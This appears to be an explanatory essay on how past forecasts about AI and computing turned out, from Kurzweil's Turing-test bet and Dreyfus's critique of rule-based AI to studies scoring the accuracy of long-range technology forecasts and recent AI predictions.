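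Kurzweil's most important unresolved forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2010 he called the date one of his "consistent" predictions, but his 1990 book gave a range of 2020 to 2070. The 2029 date falls within that range but is far more precise, so it is much easier to get wrong.

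In 2002 he bet on it with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. The $20,000 stake, plus interest, will go to a charity the winner chooses. They agreed on a demanding version of the test, in which three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings also have to place it at least level with two of the three people.

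The long interviews matter because short ones are much easier to pass. Kurzweil reports that in 2008 a chatbot called Elbot fooled three of 12 judges in a contest, though nobody thought it was intelligent. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which judges had to choose between a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This is strong evidence that machines can pass the short test, but it doesn't settle the bet.

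The bet was still open in December 2026, with three years left. Kurzweil's position is much stronger than it was in 2010. In a film he made at the time, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argued that this would still make him "essentially correct", though he accepted that Kapor would win the money. A pass in 2033 would count here as late, with a delay ratio of 34 ÷ 30, or about 1.1.

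Some of his other forecasts are not yet due. In 1990 he predicted telephone calls with lifelike three-dimensional images by 2050, and in 1999 he expected people to copy their brains into computers by the 2030s. In 2026, nobody was close to copying a human brain.

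## Did the sceptics predict better?

The best-known sceptics were mostly right that programs built from hand-written rules would stall, and some said so years in advance. They did much worse at predicting what computers could never do. Later accounts exaggerate the famous warnings of an "AI winter". Most people who publicly discussed one in 1984 thought it unlikely.

### Dreyfus's argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, who worked with computers at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. Brey (2001) writes that RAND hired Hubert to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who then vigorously criticised his report. As Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), research on games, problem solving and translation had followed the same course, with early success on simple tasks and then very slow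 progress, while pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. His explanation has four steps:

1. Skilled people don't work mainly by following rules. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn. The player "zeroes in" on part of the board and only then starts "counting out" possible moves.
2. A program can use only the facts and distinctions that someone has made explicit.
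3. Outside closed worlds such as games, nobody can list everything that might matter. A horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough for placing a bet, but a race could turn on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checks every such possibility never finishes. One that ignores some of them will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.
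4. Rule-based programs will therefore do well on closed, fully specified tasks and stall on the rest.

Simon could reply that the chess player searches unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if unconscious search is fast and accurate, the player ever switches to slowly and consciously counting out moves. Simon's own later experiments suggested that chess masters recognise tens of thousands of familiar patterns, which supports Dreyfus's view that players recognise promising positions before they start counting. But Simon thought a program could recognise patterns too, so the two men really disagreed about whether this ability was beyond programs.

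In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus added that people use their bodies, needs and practical situation to pick out what is relevant, and that a program has none of these. He and Stuart applied the argument to expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986). An earlier, shorter version, *Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984), uses driving as an example. A learner follows rules, such as staying 200 feet behind the next car at 25 miles per hour. An expert driver no longer uses the rules and responds to similarities with thousands of remembered situations. They argued that an expert who has to state rules for a knowledge engineer goes back to a beginner's rules, so the program is better than a beginner but worse than the expert.

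Dreyfus also made a much broader claim. In 1965 he wrote that significant progress on the harder tasks would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing prototype was the human brain. In 1984 he and his brother wrote that most expertise depends on human qualities that a machine can never mimic. Someone can accept the case against hand-written rules and still reject this broader claim, because a program that learns from examples may pick up distinctions that nobody has stated.

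### How his claims turned out

Dreyfus sorted tasks by how far he thought people could program a digital computer to do them. The table shows two tests of his list, first against programs that relied on hand-written rules and search, and then against any program on a digital computer.

| Task | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | Hand-written rules and search | Any digital computer by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
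| Checkers | Possible | World champion in 1994 | Yes |
| Reading typed pages | Possible | Yes, by the 1970s | Yes |
| Chess | Possible only to a small extent | World champion beaten in 1997 | Yes |
| Go | Possible only to a small extent | Amateur level | Yes, from 2016 |
| Proving hard theorems | Possible only to a small extent | A few, such as the Robbins problem in 1996 | Yes |
| Translating ordinary language | Impossible | Only on narrow subjects | Yes, from about 2016 |
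| Recognising varied or distorted patterns | Impossible | Unreliable | Yes, from about 2012 |
| Solving riddles | Impossible | No | Yes, in the 2020s |

His view of rule-based programs was largely right, with chess as the main exception. He had written that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot", but added that in chess this was only a practical objection, since a machine could in principle calculate every line. Deep Blue won mostly by counting out possible moves, and it didn't need to calculate every line or play as people do.

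Every "impossible" in the table was wrong as a claim about digital computers. The programs that succeeded ran on ordinary digital hardware, but they learned from examples and so avoided the second step of Dreyfus's argument. For instance, he thought that a computer would get caught in a circle when interpreting language, since the meaning of each word depends on the others. A modern translation program represents every word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts each list based on the others, so it doesn't have to settle the meaning of one word before starting on the next.

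Dreyfus seems to have understood skill better than he understood computers, judging by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its neural networks picked out promising moves, much like what Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and a search then followed up their consequences, much like his "counting out". Both parts ran on digital computers.

The Dreyfus brothers made a stronger claim about expert systems than they needed to, writing that no program using experts' rules would "ever surpass those experts". In the small 1979 meningitis test, which their article doesn't mention, MYCIN had already scored slightly higher than Stanford specialists. Their main example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which never became champion despite 35 years of work. Ten years later the program Chinook held the world title, using deep search and a scoring system that its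 developers had tuned by hand.

They also quoted David Levy, who had just beaten the computer chess champion 4–0 and now said a machine victory over the human world champion was "a lot further away than I thought". In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0. The brothers were right about most expert systems, but the word "ever" made their claim a bad forecast.

### The case for Dreyfus and the complaints against him

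Muehlhauser read the 1965 report expecting to dislike it and concluded that its criticisms of the AI of the time were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He found that AI researchers hardly responded to it, and that those who did often misrepresented it. He says other writers, including Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in their 2014 review, also think Dreyfus was right on many counts but sometimes overstated his case and took an unhelpful tone. Muehlhauser admits that he can't know how he would have judged the report without knowing what happened in the next fifty years.

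Muehlhauser also defends Dreyfus's broader claim. He thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" loosely to mean one that ran the kinds of programs people were then writing. This reading has some support, because Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, and said the obstacles were ignorance of the brain's equations and the time the calculation would take. But he ended by calling for "non-digital automata", which is hard to read as a remark about programming style. Muehlhauser's interpretation makes Dreyfus's argument about rules defensible, but not his forecast that progress would need different hardware.

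Researchers complained partly about Dreyfus's manners. He had compared them to alchemists and to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote the sharpest reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), in which he mocked an argument that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right about this. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people of varying ability, including all its matches against beginners. A draft of Papert's paper also has a chapter called "Liars?", about the charge that Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties.

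Other complaints were weaker. Critics enjoyed Dreyfus's loss to an MIT chess program in 1967, but he had written only that no program *yet* played even amateur chess. A reviewer of the 1972 book for The New York Review of Books made a better point, that much of the evidence was ageing and another story of a chess program losing wasn't very interesting. A list of failures shows only that a method has not worked so far, so Dreyfus needed his argument about rules to show that it would keep failing. That argument has held up much better than his examples.

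### Lighthill's forecasts and Weizenbaum's objections

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, spent two months studying AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two, building robots. He attributed past disappointments mainly to the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a program's store of knowledge gets larger.

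Unlike Dreyfus, Lighthill gave his forecasts a time limit, looking 25 years ahead and refusing to speculate beyond the end of the century. He was right that general systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in that period, and that the 1970s were too early for computers to teach whole subjects in natural language. His forecasts were much closer than those of some of the scientists who wrote to him, who had suggested that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

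He was less accurate about handwriting recognition, which he said appeared "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s a neural network from Bell Laboratories was reading the handwritten amounts on more than a tenth of American cheques.

Lighthill mainly predicted that AI would break up, with automation joining engineering and brain modelling joining psychology and biology, while the work meant to connect the two lost prestige and then funding. He was partly right. By the 1990s, researchers in vision, speech and robotics had their own conferences and often avoided the term "AI". But the field never fully split, and after 2012 neural networks brought its branches closer together. In Britain, Lighthill's survey also helped cause the loss of funding he had predicted, because the funding body that commissioned it lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

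In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and didn't cite any specific papers. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the report itself that the middle category was basic research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, with its own aims, and not a bridge. The deep-learning systems of the 2010s support Sutherland's view, since they came out of general research on learning and then spread to many applications.

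Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT mostly made moral arguments about computers rather than forecasts. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do jobs such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they could, because those jobs require human understanding and respect. Later machines can't prove this right or wrong. He did make one checkable forecast, that speech-recognition machines would be so expensive that only governments and perhaps a few very large corporations could afford them. He was wrong, since smartphones now have speech recognition.

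### The warnings of 1982 to 1984

The idea of an AI winter reached many researchers at their association's conference in Austin, Texas, in August 1984. The mood in the exhibition hall was optimistic. A journalist writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation quoted one vendor's brochure: "We've built a better brain."

Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by describing a worst case for AI five years ahead. DARPA's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan's Fifth Generation project would lead nowhere, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. The transcript does not support the common belief that McDermott and his colleagues predicted the AI winter.

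| Speaker | Expectation in 1984 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott, Yale | Even a milder version of the winter was unlikely | Wrong: funding and investment fell from 1987 |
| Roger Schank, Yale | Corporate AI groups might disappoint, and executives would then complain to top defence officials | Right about the disappointment; there is little evidence that such complaints caused the cuts |
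| Ron Ohlander, DARPA | Weak companies would fail, but government funding would hold up or grow | Right about companies, wrong about DARPA's funding after 1987 |
| B. Chandrasekaran, Ohio State | Perhaps an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrank instead of bursting | Fairly close for research, too mild for the vendors |
| John McDermott, Carnegie Mellon | Disappointed customers would become better informed, not withdraw their support | Wrong for many customers |

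McDermott's worst case came closer to happening than he expected. DARPA cancelled the vehicle project within four years, and Japan's project had almost no commercial effect. The name changes in his scenario had already begun, since a businessman in the audience said his company was trying to drop the terms "AI" and "expert systems". But some start-ups survived, and Japan didn't abandon computing.

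The web page *This week in The History of AI* credits Marvin Minsky and Schank with warning of a winter at this meeting, three years before it came. Schank did say yes when a former student asked whether doomsday was coming, but his main fear was that researchers would stop doing science because business paid better. Minsky wasn't on the panel and doesn't speak in the transcript.

That year, according to Muehlhauser, *Fortune* reported that Minsky and Schank thought expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computing was cheaper. The article predicted that such systems would improve on human experts in very few jobs. This forecast had no number or deadline, but it described the next fifteen years well. The article also said that programs that gather information from many sources and draw conclusions were almost certainly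 "years and years away", and they took about four decades to arrive.

The clearest early warning was even older. In *Fortune* in 1982, Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" followed by great disappointment, as had happened before. He gave no date, but the slump began five years later.

### Did the sceptics foresee what would work?

Dreyfus came closest, mainly by borrowing from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1961 Shannon had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. This is a fair description of a neural network, although engineers simulate such networks on conventional machines. Shannon was also sensible about timing. In 1963 he called research on artificial neurons important in the long run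 but didn't expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

Dreyfus recommended that people and computers work together in the short run. He thought a chess player who chose the interesting lines and let a machine count out the alternatives would be formidable. Garry Kasparov organised the first serious match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Dreyfus's advice was good for several decades, until chess programs became so strong that human partners added little.

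Most other sceptics did not look to neural networks for progress. Lighthill expected it to come from detailed human knowledge of each problem, which expert systems tried to use, and thought that learning to recognise words was feasible only for tiny vocabularies. Schank thought the field needed new ideas, and an enormous amount of engineering to give machines knowledge unless they could learn it themselves. Even Papert, who attacked Dreyfus for underrating computers, had doubts about neural networks. In 1969 he and Minsky published a book proving that simple networks couldn't do certain tasks, and funding for the approach soon dwindled.

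When neural networks revived in the 1980s, the Dreyfus brothers welcomed them as a sign that intelligence didn't need explicit rules. But in a 1988 essay they doubted that a network could generalise as people do unless it shared much of the brain's structure and had human needs, emotions and something like a human body. Language models have no body and lack these needs and emotions, but by 2026 they could follow most ordinary conversation.

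## Which kinds of forecast failed, and why?

Among forecasts that something would change, those about the speed, size and price of computers did best, though only about half came true on time. Forecasts of human-level AI, of sales and of use in organisations nearly all failed. None of the usual explanations fits every case, but the most useful is that forecasters could estimate how long familiar work would take, but not when somebody would find a new method.

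### Results by type

The table sorts 86 dated forecasts and targets. "On time" means the event happened by the deadline, and partial successes don't count. The table leaves out claims of "never", disputed quotations and forecasts that are not yet due. Its last row covers forecasts that a problem would persist or that a change would not happen by a given date.

| Type of forecast | Who made them | Cases | On time | Delay ratio |
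|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trends | Moravec, Evans, Kurzweil, the Fifth Generation committee | 9 | 5 | 0.7 to 1.3 (3 cases) |
| Narrow abilities, project milestones | DARPA | 8 | 4 | 1.1 and 1.3 (2 late cases) |
| Narrow abilities, other forecasts | Simon, the 1973 Delphi panel, Kurzweil and others | 24 | 4, or 8 on a generous reading | Median 3.3 (19 cases) |
| General intelligence | Good, Simon, Minsky, Vinge, two groups in Michie's poll | 8 | 0 | 1.1 to 4.0 so far |
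| Sales | INPUT, Ovum, Harmon and others | 11 | 1 | 2.0 (1 case) |
| Use inside organisations | Du Pont, Giuliano, Hunt and Hunt | 3 | 0 | 1.6 and 5.0 (2 cases) |
| Effects on society | Evans, Kurzweil, government statisticians and others | 11 | 2 | None can be calculated |
| Little or no change | Lighthill, the National Academies panel and others | 12 | 9 | Not applicable |

These numbers are small, and many of the cases are related. Five of the 11 sales forecasts come from one issue of Harmon's newsletter. The table also doesn't separate near misses from wild errors. Harmon's forecast for copies of Lisp-based tools was only 13% too high, but it counts as a failure, as does Arthur D. Little's $12 billion forecast.

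The difference between forecasts of machines and forecasts of their effects is probably real, because it also appears in an earlier period. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Specialists in a field did no better than anyone else.

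Wise found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. In the table, predictions of no change look much more accurate, but this is little evidence of skill, because most of them denied something dramatic, such as mass unemployment by 2000, and dramatic things rarely happen by the predicted date. The three that failed were Lighthill's view that handwriting recognition was out of reach and two researchers' predictions in 1984 that AI would avoid a slump in funding.

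### Do the usual explanations fit?

A cause that explains the failures should be present when forecasts failed and absent when they succeeded. Five causes recur in accounts of the period, and each has at least one case that fits this pattern poorly.

Some forecasts failed because people assumed an early success would continue. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that called this the "first-step fallacy": a simple system works, people take it for the first step towards a practical intelligent machine, and the next step proves impractical because the possibilities multiply. Machine translation is a good example, since the hand-written rules that worked for weather forecasts failed on general text. Chess is an exception, because searching through possible moves did scale up, even though Simon's date was wrong. This may be because the best human players improved much more slowly than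 computers did.

People also mistook demonstrations for products. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recommends separating five claims: that something is feasible, that a prototype works, that someone uses it in earnest, that customers adopt it widely, and that it has a large economic effect. The automated motorway near San Diego had a working prototype on time in 1997 but got no further. XCON is a counterexample, a university prototype that became a system handling nearly all of DEC's VAX-11 orders. Mistaking demonstrations for products also can't explain INPUT's sales forecasts, because expert-system tools were already on the market when it made them.

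The makers of Lisp machines expected special hardware to keep its lead over ordinary computers, and that mistaken forecast best explains Symbolics's collapse. IBM's special chips for Deep Blue did work, but IBM needed to be ahead for only one match, while Symbolics had to stay ahead every year to keep selling machines. Hardware can't be the main reason the market disappointed, because the vendors whose tools ran on ordinary computers faded too.

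Forecasters often had reasons to promise too much. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that when money for AI was scarce, he and other researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This explanation fits Arthur D. Little, which sold expert systems and forecast the largest market, but not the Delphi panel of 1973. The panel's members answered anonymously and had little to gain from any particular date, yet on a strict reading their dates were too early for eight of the nine prototypes.

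AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses predictions collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a rough idea of how much public forecasts differ from survey answers. AI Impacts compared seven surveys about human-level AI with public statements by similar people. Three surveys had median dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, three fell within the statements' range, and one was two years earlier. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at around a decade. Incentives may explain some of it, but people with exciting views are also more likely to publish them.

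The last explanation is that forecasters copied one another. Kurzweil's 1990 book repeated someone else's inflated forecast of the AI market. By Muehlhauser's count, 18 of the 65 forecasts in the MIRI collection came from futurists who used the same few mailing lists in the 1990s or were in regular contact with people who did. These forecasts are much weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be. But copying doesn't explain where an error came from in the first place. Simon was one of the first people to forecast a computer chess champion, so he had hardly anyone to copy.

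### Steady work and missing ideas

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs an insight. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but their announced dates are seldom ridiculous. Nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come, especially if they don't know which insight is missing.

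This distinction explains much of the table. Thousands of engineers steadily made chips cheaper, and Moravec could extend that trend. Dictation and general translation became possible only with programs that learned from examples. The Delphi panel didn't know these abilities depended on such programs, so it expected them to take about ten more years of work.

The distinction doesn't fit the outcomes perfectly. Chess was mostly grind, yet Simon's forecast took four times as long to come true as he had allowed. The distinction also doesn't explain how forecasts about sales, jobs or office paper turned out, because those outcomes depended on what millions of people chose to do.

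Optimism alone does not explain why sales forecasts failed, because optimism about computers was sometimes right. *Predicting the market evolution of computers* (2004) concludes that expectations for computers in general soared after 1950, "saved only by the fact" that sales soared as well. Forecasters of the expert-systems market may have been no more optimistic than other computer analysts, but fewer people wanted expert systems.

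### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known study of this kind concerns *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in science and industry to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Scores of 1 and 2 meant remarkable and good predictions, respectively, that had come true, while 3 meant "not yet", 4 "just wrong" and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

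The judges passed about 45% of the forecasts. The share was about 80% for computers and communication, and no more than half in each of the other eight fields. The forecasts they rated highest included cheap high-capacity communication and "pervasive business use of computers". They rated human hibernation lasting months or years lowest.

The 80% figure is consistent with the good record of hardware forecasts, but it doesn't show that business use is easy to predict. Kahn and Wiener put no number on "pervasive" and allowed 33 years. Du Pont's forecast of 2,000 expert systems within about two years was much easier to get wrong.

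Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, used the study to check the forecasters' confidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims on their list. This may not mean they expected 90% to come true, but another passage supports that reading. They said they would accept even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Those odds range from five to one against, a probability of 17% (1 ÷ 6), to five to one in favour, a probability of 83% (5 ÷ 6). If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the second, they must have given each item on the main list a probability above 83%.

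On that reading, they should have expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true, and about 45 did. Untrained people do better on general-knowledge questions, where they are right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell how hard the list was to forecast.

### Do trends beat experts?

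Carie Mullins of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology checked a larger and more varied set of forecasts. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports, mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s, about subjects such as population, energy and technology. Each forecast was for at least ten years ahead. The team could establish the outcomes of 435.

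A forecast counted as a success if the event took within 30% of the predicted time, a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. A forecast could therefore also fail by being too pessimistic. Moravec's prediction of a supercomputer with the brain's speed would narrowly fail, because the machine arrived after 15 years instead of 22, a ratio of 0.68.

By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. The table shows the methods with more than ten cases.

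| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends in words | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |
| Random guess, as calculated by Mullins | – | – | 21% |

The experts' 16% is lower than the random guess in the table, but the difference could easily be chance. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Results for numerical trends ranged from 20% for a United Nations study of agriculture to 68% for a NASA study of space. With so few reports, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the effects of the subject and the forecasters.

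Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while numerical methods were better for predicting when. The Delphi panel's record looks similar, since most of the prototypes it predicted arrived, but decades late. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though they couldn't explain why.

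Forecasts based on numerical trends can still be wrong. Luu blames Kurzweil's poor score partly on his assumption that rapid progress must continue. Kurzweil's extrapolations of computer speed were reasonable, but he was wrong more often when he used them to predict what people would buy or do.

Mullins's study found no clear difference in accuracy between shorter-term and longer-term forecasts. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The rates are similar partly because the scoring rule allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast but nine years in a thirty-year one. Fye and colleagues found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, and a later study for the Pentagon confirmed this with 1,055 forecasts, according to New Space Economy. Both studies included forecasts for less than ten years ahead.

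Mullins also concluded that long-range forecasts are as likely to give dates that are too late as too early. That would make the AI forecasts unusual, since most of them were too early. But she could calculate the error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis whose events had happened. The other 187 include any that were much too optimistic. Some of the apparent pessimism is also odd. For example, the RAND experts predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, even though armies had used the bazooka since 1942.

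Long-range forecasts have done better in at least one field. Experts rated the accuracy of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 at 0.76 on average, according to *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. Armed forces order much of their equipment years in advance, which may make military technology easier to predict.

### Why most old forecasts teach so little

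The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, but was disappointed with it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from past efforts. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

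In Mullins's study, 41% of the forecasts her team checked needed moderate or heavy interpretation, and someone else might have interpreted them differently. The team used a dictionary of standard interpretations for loose words, which may be why Mullins rejected only eight of her 769 forecasts as too vague.

Precise forecasts also caused trouble, because Mullins treated each one as a prediction of when something would *first* happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. It was right by the ordinary meaning of the words, but she marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

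Even if every forecast were scored perfectly, the success rates would be hard to interpret. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and a 50% success rate is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but terrible for someone who claimed 90%. There is also rarely a simple alternative to compare the forecasts with, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past figures. Both problems apply to the 86 forecasts about AI and computing. Good's forecast, which he called "more probable than not", is one of the few with even a rough probability.

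### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

A popular explanation for failed AI forecasts is that people always put human-level AI about twenty years ahead, close enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them soon. Armstrong and Sotala tested this with the 95 predictions in the original MIRI collection that gave dates. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

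Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts were indistinguishable from amateurs, and their explanation is plausible. People develop good judgment when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, which they can't do when predicting the arrival of a machine that has never existed.

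The "Maes-Garreau law" is the idea that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. It was tested and rejected because only 12 of 55 predictions were within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts with amateurs was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, with "expert authority" as one option. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

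Armstrong then recounted, grouping people by their actual work. The share of predictions for 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers working specifically on general intelligence, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. These differences don't show which group was more accurate.

The claim about twenty years has held up better, but was never very strong. Even in the original data, almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the range of 16 to 25 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still reports the pattern, with a warning that the dataset is limited.

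AI Impacts later cleaned the collection, removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and some biased entries, and adding a few missing ones. This left 65 predictions. Their median put AI 30 years away, and all six from before 1980 gave a shorter time. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. The earliest published forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones, which is hard to reconcile with forecasters always putting AI twenty years away.

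Muehlhauser doubts that the collection supports any strong conclusion. Of its 65 forecasts, 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, most of which appeared on a website that MIRI had created. People with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. The original list also counted Michie's whole poll as a single prediction, although the poll had about as many respondents as the cleaned list has entries.

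## What does this record imply for forecasts made today?

The expert-systems record is a good reason to doubt forecasts that organisations or societies will change quickly. It is a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because in recent years forecasters have underestimated AI's test results more often than overestimated them.

### The case for a discount

The argument for marking down today's forecasts has four steps:

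1. Most forecasts of AI progress from the expert-systems era were too early.
2. Today's forecasts are of the same kind.
3. Forecasters still make the same mistake.
4. Today's dates are therefore probably too early, and by a similar factor.

The old forecasts of human-level AI, sales and use in organisations were too early, but those about hardware and narrow tasks were more accurate. Discounting all of today's forecasts by the same amount would ignore this difference.

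Whether the expert-systems record applies to today's forecasts depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that someone compares a new forecast with. Forecasters haven't changed much, since AI companies still need investors and authors still need readers. The terms are also still vague. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, mentions a colleague who knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. But the technology is different. Expert systems stalled largely because people had to write down what specialists knew, whereas language models learn from text. They could still stall, but probably for some other reason.

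A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose someone had predicted every December from 1960 that a computer would be world chess champion within twenty years. By the end of 1996, 17 of these forecasts would have failed and none would have succeeded. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov five months later, so the 20 forecasts still open would have come true.

Deciding how much to discount today's forecasts is another problem. General abilities typically took about 3.3 times as long to arrive as forecasters predicted. Applying that ratio to a forecast for the end of 2031 would move it to the middle of 2043. This adjustment makes sense only if forecasters still underestimate the time needed, and recent results can show whether they do.

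### How similar are the two booms?

Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the current one in language models. In both, a single technique attracted researchers and investors and needed special hardware. At the main American AI conference, he found one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title in 2022 and 264 in 2025, which was still less than a tenth of the papers. He also cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, which recalls the expert-system prototypes that never became working systems.

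The differences are at least as important. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. After adjusting for inflation, the later figure is over 80 times as large, although it includes mergers and acquisitions. Manufacturers made few Lisp machines and sold them mainly to research laboratories, whereas some of the richest companies in the world make today's AI chips. 78% of organisations now use AI for at least one function.

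The 78% and 95% figures are compatible because they measure different things. A company with one AI program in one department counts as a user, while the MIT project counted a pilot as failing if it had no measurable effect on profit. Both could describe a technology that nearly everyone has tried but few have reorganised their work around. The extra money doesn't settle the matter either, because a bigger investment needs bigger sales to justify it.

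Senator thinks a boom can end in three ways:

- **Disillusionment:** the technology disappoints people and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems.
- **Realism:** people learn what the technology can and can't do, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion:** the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

He hopes for realism and thinks it far more likely than the extremes, but doesn't rule out an explosion. He gives no probabilities, and one earlier boom isn't enough to estimate them. He deliberately leaves aside whether language models can reason or will stop making things up, so his comparison is more useful for thinking about funding and adoption than about the models' abilities.

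### How have forecasts done since 2015?

Several groups have made precise forecasts about AI, some of which have now come due. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scores two surveys in which AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) analyses a contest on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey about 2025 run by the website AI Digest.

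| Forecasters | Questions with a result | Expected too little | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers, 2016 | 16 of 32, by 2023 | 6 milestones | 8 milestones |
| About 740 AI researchers, 2022 | 9 of 32, by 2023 | 9 milestones | None |
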